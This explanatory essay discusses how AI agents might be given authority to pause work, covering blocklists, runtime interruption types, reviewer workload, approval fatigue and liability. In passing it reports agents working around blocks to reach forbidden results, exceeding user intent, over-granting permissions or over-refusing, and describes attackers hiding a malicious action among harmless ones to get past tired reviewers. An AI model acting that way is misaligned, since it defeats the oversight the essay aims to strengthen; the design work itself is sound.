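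Some software avoids this by blocking the worst actions outright. Factory's *Autonomy Level*, a page of documentation for the company's coding agent, describes a list of commands that can't run even with approval, including those that wipe a file system or format a disk. The software works out which program a command would run, so the agent can't hide a blocked command inside another one. Individual projects can add commands to an organization's policy but can't weaken it. The autonomy level set by the user governs any command that isn't listed, so a dangerous unlisted command can still run.

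OpenAI combines these methods in its always-on agents, called dots, which work across whatever apps the user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules, which let users define what a dot can do on its own, and a separate check before it acts. A separate check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not stop to ask.

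A more ambitious design includes many responses besides allowing and blocking. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six kinds of interruption, which the software can make at seven points between the agent's first plan and the final record of what it did. The examples in the table illustrate how these interruptions might apply to an agent that handles refunds.

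| Interruption | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Pause | Hold the refund where it is |
| Escalate | Ask a manager to decide |
| Narrow | Let the agent read accounts but no longer pay from them |
| Modify | Cut a $900 refund to the $500 limit |
| Defer | Wait until the returned goods arrive |
| Rollback | Reverse a refund that has already gone out |

Having several options matters because problems often don't require a full halt. Narrowing the agent's powers lets it continue the safe part of the job while a person considers the rest. Rollback is the equivalent of Toyota's repair area, and both work only for faults that somebody can still fix afterwards.

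Tallam's software also takes earlier actions into account when it checks a new one. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and to send email, but sending an email just after reading the files could leak them. A system that checks each request separately would approve both, but Tallam's keeps a record of the first and could stop the second. When one agent delegates to another, the second never has more authority than the first, so a team of agents can't get around a restriction by passing the task along. Permissions can also expire, so an agent that resumes after a week's wait may have to ask again, which is sensible if the facts have changed.

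By default, an action goes ahead only if every relevant part of the system clears it, so a crashed checker or a lost message blocks the work instead of letting it through. In tests of the core software, the limits on delegated authority held in every trial. Each decision took a few millionths of a second, so checking every action would add almost no delay until a person has to answer. But Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents, and the trials didn't measure how often it would stop the right actions or hold up harmless ones. The software also relies on whoever wrote the policy to know when a pause is needed.

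## Giving AI agents authority to pause: what carries over

A company that lets AI agents pause has to decide what justifies a pause, how far it goes, what happens if nobody answers, and who can end it. Toyota and the hospitals had to settle much the same questions. Their experience helps with each one, but agents differ from junior staff in ways that sometimes change the design.

### What may trigger a pause

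A written list, like the one the Johns Hopkins nurses used, is the easiest place to start. An agent's list might require it to pause before deleting data that has no backup, before paying more than a set amount, or when a file turns out to be missing.

The instruction "Pause if the action is risky" is much less useful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and label 125 actions by coding agents. It labeled 45 of the actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but if a company leaves "risky" undefined, how much risk its agent takes will depend on how the model interprets the word.

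An agent also needs permission to pause over doubts that aren't on the list, but some problems never raise a doubt. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article about interrupting AI systems, describes an assistant that drifts away from its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies a stop. Like Memorial's automatic delta after eight hours of surgery, the software could pause the agent after a set number of actions and compare its work with the original request, whether or not the agent has noticed anything wrong.

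Training that rewards finished tasks can discourage an agent from pausing, even though it doesn't fear dismissal. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examined agents that encounter permission pop-ups while operating phone apps. On average, the four models granted between 21 and 64 percent of requests above the lowest permission level.

Stricter instructions reduced this but could go too far. In a contacts app, they cut one model's approval of the higher-level requests from 60 percent to 2 percent, but its approval of the lowest-level requests also fell, from 100 percent to 13 percent. Developers therefore need to reward the right pauses and penalize needless ones. They should also reward a reasonable pause that turns up nothing, or the model will learn to pause only when it is nearly certain something is wrong, like the nurse who fears looking foolish.

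### Signaling, pausing or holding

A note is usually enough for a reversible step, but an irreversible one calls for a pause until an authorized person answers. It is harder to justify letting an agent hold the work until the agent is satisfied, a power Toyota's workers don't have either. If the agent were mistaken, its owner would have to persuade it before the work could resume.

An agent can still refuse to take a step itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending the user's secrets to an outside address. The agent doesn't carry out these actions, but the user keeps control of the work and can still go ahead by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

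Whoever answers also needs to know why the agent paused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, "Send the report to Dana" looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the report lists everyone's salary and Dana works for a competitor. The agent's message should therefore explain what the action would do, whether anyone could undo it, and what will happen if nobody replies.

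### If nobody replies

Toyota's line stops if nobody answers a worker's call for help, and railways once had a similar rule. Under an 1898 London rulebook that Perez consulted, a driver whose train set off a small warning charge on the track had to stop and treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends that agents stay paused by default if the user doesn't respond. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, adds a time limit. If no reviewer can respond while the action can still be undone without added cost, the system treats it as denied.

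Tallam's architecture also allows a pause with a time limit, after which the agent resumes. A time limit makes sense while the software finishes a quick check, but it would be dangerous when the agent is waiting for an answer from a manager on vacation, because her silence would count as consent.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns, however, that an approval gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the action would. Suppose a hospital's booking system crashes at 3 a.m. and an agent needs approval to restart a server. Waiting until morning could do more harm than restarting it. The hospital should decide in advance whether the agent waits or proceeds by default for each type of action, as Johns Hopkins did when it exempted emergencies from the nurses' stops.

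People who raise an alarm and see no response may also try something worse. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response, and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Perez notes that the alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers.

Agents may also look for alternatives when they are blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to do this after a user denies permission. This helps if the alternative is safer, but is harmful if it achieves the forbidden result another way.

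Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that can block an agent's actions. After a block, the agent gets instructions to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software refers the decision to a person. If no person is available, it ends the process.

### Leaving a task half done

An agent should ask before a step that takes effect outside its own software, such as sending a payment. Tallam identifies the moment before that step as the last point at which the system can prevent an action rather than compensate for it afterward.

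Perez suggests that the law could postpone that point by requiring a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file would stay recoverable for a time. People would have longer to respond, and the agent might also ask fewer questions, since it could safely go ahead with more steps.

A stopped task also has to remain safe while it waits. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes were set to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on its air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. Nothing then maintained the air pressure, and the train eventually rolled into the town, where 47 people died.

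The loose ends a paused agent leaves will usually be less dangerous, such as a file nobody else can edit or a login that stays open. The task's designer should mark the points where the agent can stop and specify what it has to close, release or write down at each one. The agent should also check whether anything has changed before it resumes. Perez found no AI law or policy that specifies who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence, so companies will have to decide this themselves.

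### Who may overrule the agent

The person who overrules a pause should understand the task but not benefit from approving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the roles of approver and beneficiary because an approver who profits from the agent's output has a reason not to intervene. NUMMI had this problem when group leaders under pressure to reduce downtime cleared cord pulls without asking what was wrong.

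Software outside the agent should also verify the identity and authority of anyone who tells the agent to stop or resume. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

The company should log each pause, who answered it, how long they took, and what happened afterward. Neither the agent nor the approver should be able to edit the log. Few hospitals can say how often staff honored a stop, because nobody wrote it down, but agent software could record each pause and response automatically. The log would show if an agent keeps asking needless questions or a manager overrules every pause within two seconds.

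### The load on reviewers

Suppose a company has 200 agents that each pause once every two hours, and a reviewer needs three minutes to deal with each pause. Handling the 100 pauses every hour would take 300 minutes, the full time of five reviewers.

Five reviewers would still not be enough, because pauses don't arrive evenly. When several come at once, a queue forms that the reviewers have no spare time to clear. The table shows the average wait before a reviewer starts on a pause. The waits come from a standard queueing formula, assuming that pauses arrive at random, review times vary, and agents get on with other work while they wait, so new questions keep coming.

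| Agents | Share of reviewers' time filled | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 60% | 21 seconds |
| 160 | 80% | 1.7 minutes |
| 180 | 90% | 4.6 minutes |
| 190 | 95% | 11 minutes |
| 196 | 98% | 29 minutes |
| 200 | 100% | keeps growing |

Going from 160 agents to 190 increases the work by less than a fifth but makes the wait about six times as long. A sixth reviewer would cut the average wait for 200 agents to under two minutes, so reducing the team from six to five because the sixth seems idle would be a serious mistake.

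If agents do nothing while they wait for a reviewer, the queue can only get so long, because a waiting agent asks no new questions. But with 400 agents and five reviewers, about half the agents would be idle at any time, each for around two hours.

Reviewers can also clear the queue by reading less. If they spend one minute on each pause instead of three, pauses from 200 agents take up only a third of their time and the wait almost disappears. A manager who tracks only waiting times would see this as an improvement. Some of the errors that reviewers miss will come back later as corrections or complaints, and *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that the same team may have to handle them.

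There is good evidence that people approve AI agents' permission prompts without reading them carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these prompts, though most were probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

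The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary developers. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but it can't fully explain the misses, because about five in six testers missed the dangerous command even early on. A single command may be hard to judge. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them. They may have rejected many of those for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were at least considering them. Asking for approval of a whole plan may therefore be a better use of a reviewer's three minutes than asking about each step.

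Other studies support this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users. Only three read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them appearing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

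The best remedy is for agents to ask fewer questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code produced 84 percent fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage it can do. The same cut in the example would leave 16 pauses an hour, and two reviewers could get to each one in about half a minute on average.

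*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the company slows the agents down, pauses low-priority ones or adds reviewers. The company can also put known errors in the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. Slowing the agents will be unpopular, but it reveals a shortage of reviewers right away, just as Toyota's line stops when there are too few team leaders.

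### Broad or narrow authority

The case for broad authority is that a pause costs little and the agent may be the only one to see a problem nobody thought to list. By the break-even rule, a $3 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a $10,000 mistake is above 0.03 percent.

The case for narrow authority is that each question makes the reviewer less likely to answer the next one carefully. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system asked about every action, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 percent when it asked about 64 percent of actions.

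The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't show how much real reviewers tire. Even its best policy sent nearly two thirds of actions to a person, partly because Turan chose difficult cases. The simulation therefore supports asking people somewhat less often, but not rarely.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence for narrow authority. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0 percent), and people caught only six that it missed. Having a person review every command as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

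The check did less well on real mistakes. An earlier version of it missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, usually because it treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be worse than careful human review, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The most sensible arrangement is probably to give agents broad authority to pause but narrower authority to interrupt people. An agent could pause before any irreversible step in its own work. An automated check could then decide most cases, and only the rest would go to a person. Such a check would sometimes be wrong, but the one Anthropic tested blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, and the agent usually needed one more attempt after a false block.

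Agents also have two weaknesses that a human workforce mostly lacks. The first is that copies of the same model can make the same mistake at once. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice format and all 200 agents pause. Five reviewers would need two hours to answer them individually, even though there is only one question. The system should group identical pauses so that a reviewer can answer them together. It should also try the answer on a few agents first, in case it is wrong.

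A second model may not catch the first one's error, because different models can make the same mistake. Perez had models from two rival companies independently classify 1,400 AI incidents, then rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed and corrected five. Perez chose difficult cases to recheck, so the overall error rate was probably lower.

Agents are also easier to provoke into pausing. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent, for example on a web page, might make it pause repeatedly to disrupt a business or wear out its reviewers. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got past the tired reviewer 40 percent of the time when the system sent the reviewer 88 percent of routine actions, but never when it sent 26 percent. With enough harmless actions, the more selective system failed too. A company should therefore limit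 how many pauses one outside source can cause. It should also treat a sudden surge as a possible attack and slow the agents down rather than approve requests faster.

### Own work and other people's work

An agent that pauses its own work is in a very different position from one that halts someone else's. Perez shows that safety law often makes this distinction. American workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. At California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

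This division makes sense because shutting down a refinery abruptly can cause the leak or explosion that the employee fears. Passenger alarms on modern trains work similarly. They apply the brakes at a platform, but between stations they alert the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

An agent should likewise be able to decline or pause its own tasks, but normally it should only be able to warn about other people's. If an accounting agent suspects that an invoice is fraudulent, it can hold the payment and tell the finance manager. It shouldn't be able to freeze the supplier's other accounts or stop another department's payroll. It probably knows much less about that work, and a mistake would affect people who never agreed to rely on it.

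There should be exceptions when a few minutes' delay could do great harm and a stop is easy to reverse. For example, an agent that watches for intruders might disconnect a single computer. The company should name the systems the agent can stop, limit how long the stop lasts, and have a person confirm it quickly. Perez proposes similar limits for emergency government orders, which would identify the activity to stop, expire after a short period unless renewed, and set conditions for restarting.

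The distinction is less clear when other people depend on the agent's work. If an agent pauses while it has a shop's price list locked, it may stop every sale, even though it has paused only its own task. The number of people who have to wait is what matters. A company could keep a working copy of the price list so that the shop can stay open while the agent waits, like the buffers on Toyota's line.

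### Liability for a wrongful stop

The law gives little guidance on who should pay when an AI agent stops something without good reason. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and several of the documents that require an ability to stop don't specify who is liable for using it wrongly.

Older rules penalize misuse. London's railway bylaws, for instance, fine anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". One British rail operator recorded 219 deliberate misuses of its alarms in a single year, so the threat of a fine evidently doesn't deter everyone. A fine can't deter an AI agent, which has no money to lose. Any penalty has to influence the company that built the agent or the one that gave it authority to pause.

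"Reasonable cause" is still a good standard, because it judges a stop by what was known at the time, not by the outcome. A company whose agent halted a shipment on good evidence shouldn't have to pay merely because the cargo proved safe, but it should have to pay if it had ignored a long record of false alarms from that agent. The developer might share the liability if it knew about the fault and didn't disclose it.

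The penalties for false stops and missed stops also have to be balanced. If companies are penalized for every false stop but never for a missed one, they will adjust their agents to keep going. Factories had the same incentive when managers counted downtime but not the defects that reached customers.

Blame shouldn't automatically fall on the person who answered the agent's question, either. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. A reviewer who has to answer 20 questions an hour could easily end up in that position. The company chose the number of agents and reviewers, so it had much more control over whether the reviewer could answer carefully.

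When an agent pauses its own work, its owner and the customer can agree in advance on who pays for the delay. If an agent mistakenly halts a stranger's business, the stranger has no such agreement and may have to sue to recover the loss. A company should therefore set up a quick appeal and a way to pay compensation before it lets its agents stop other people's work.
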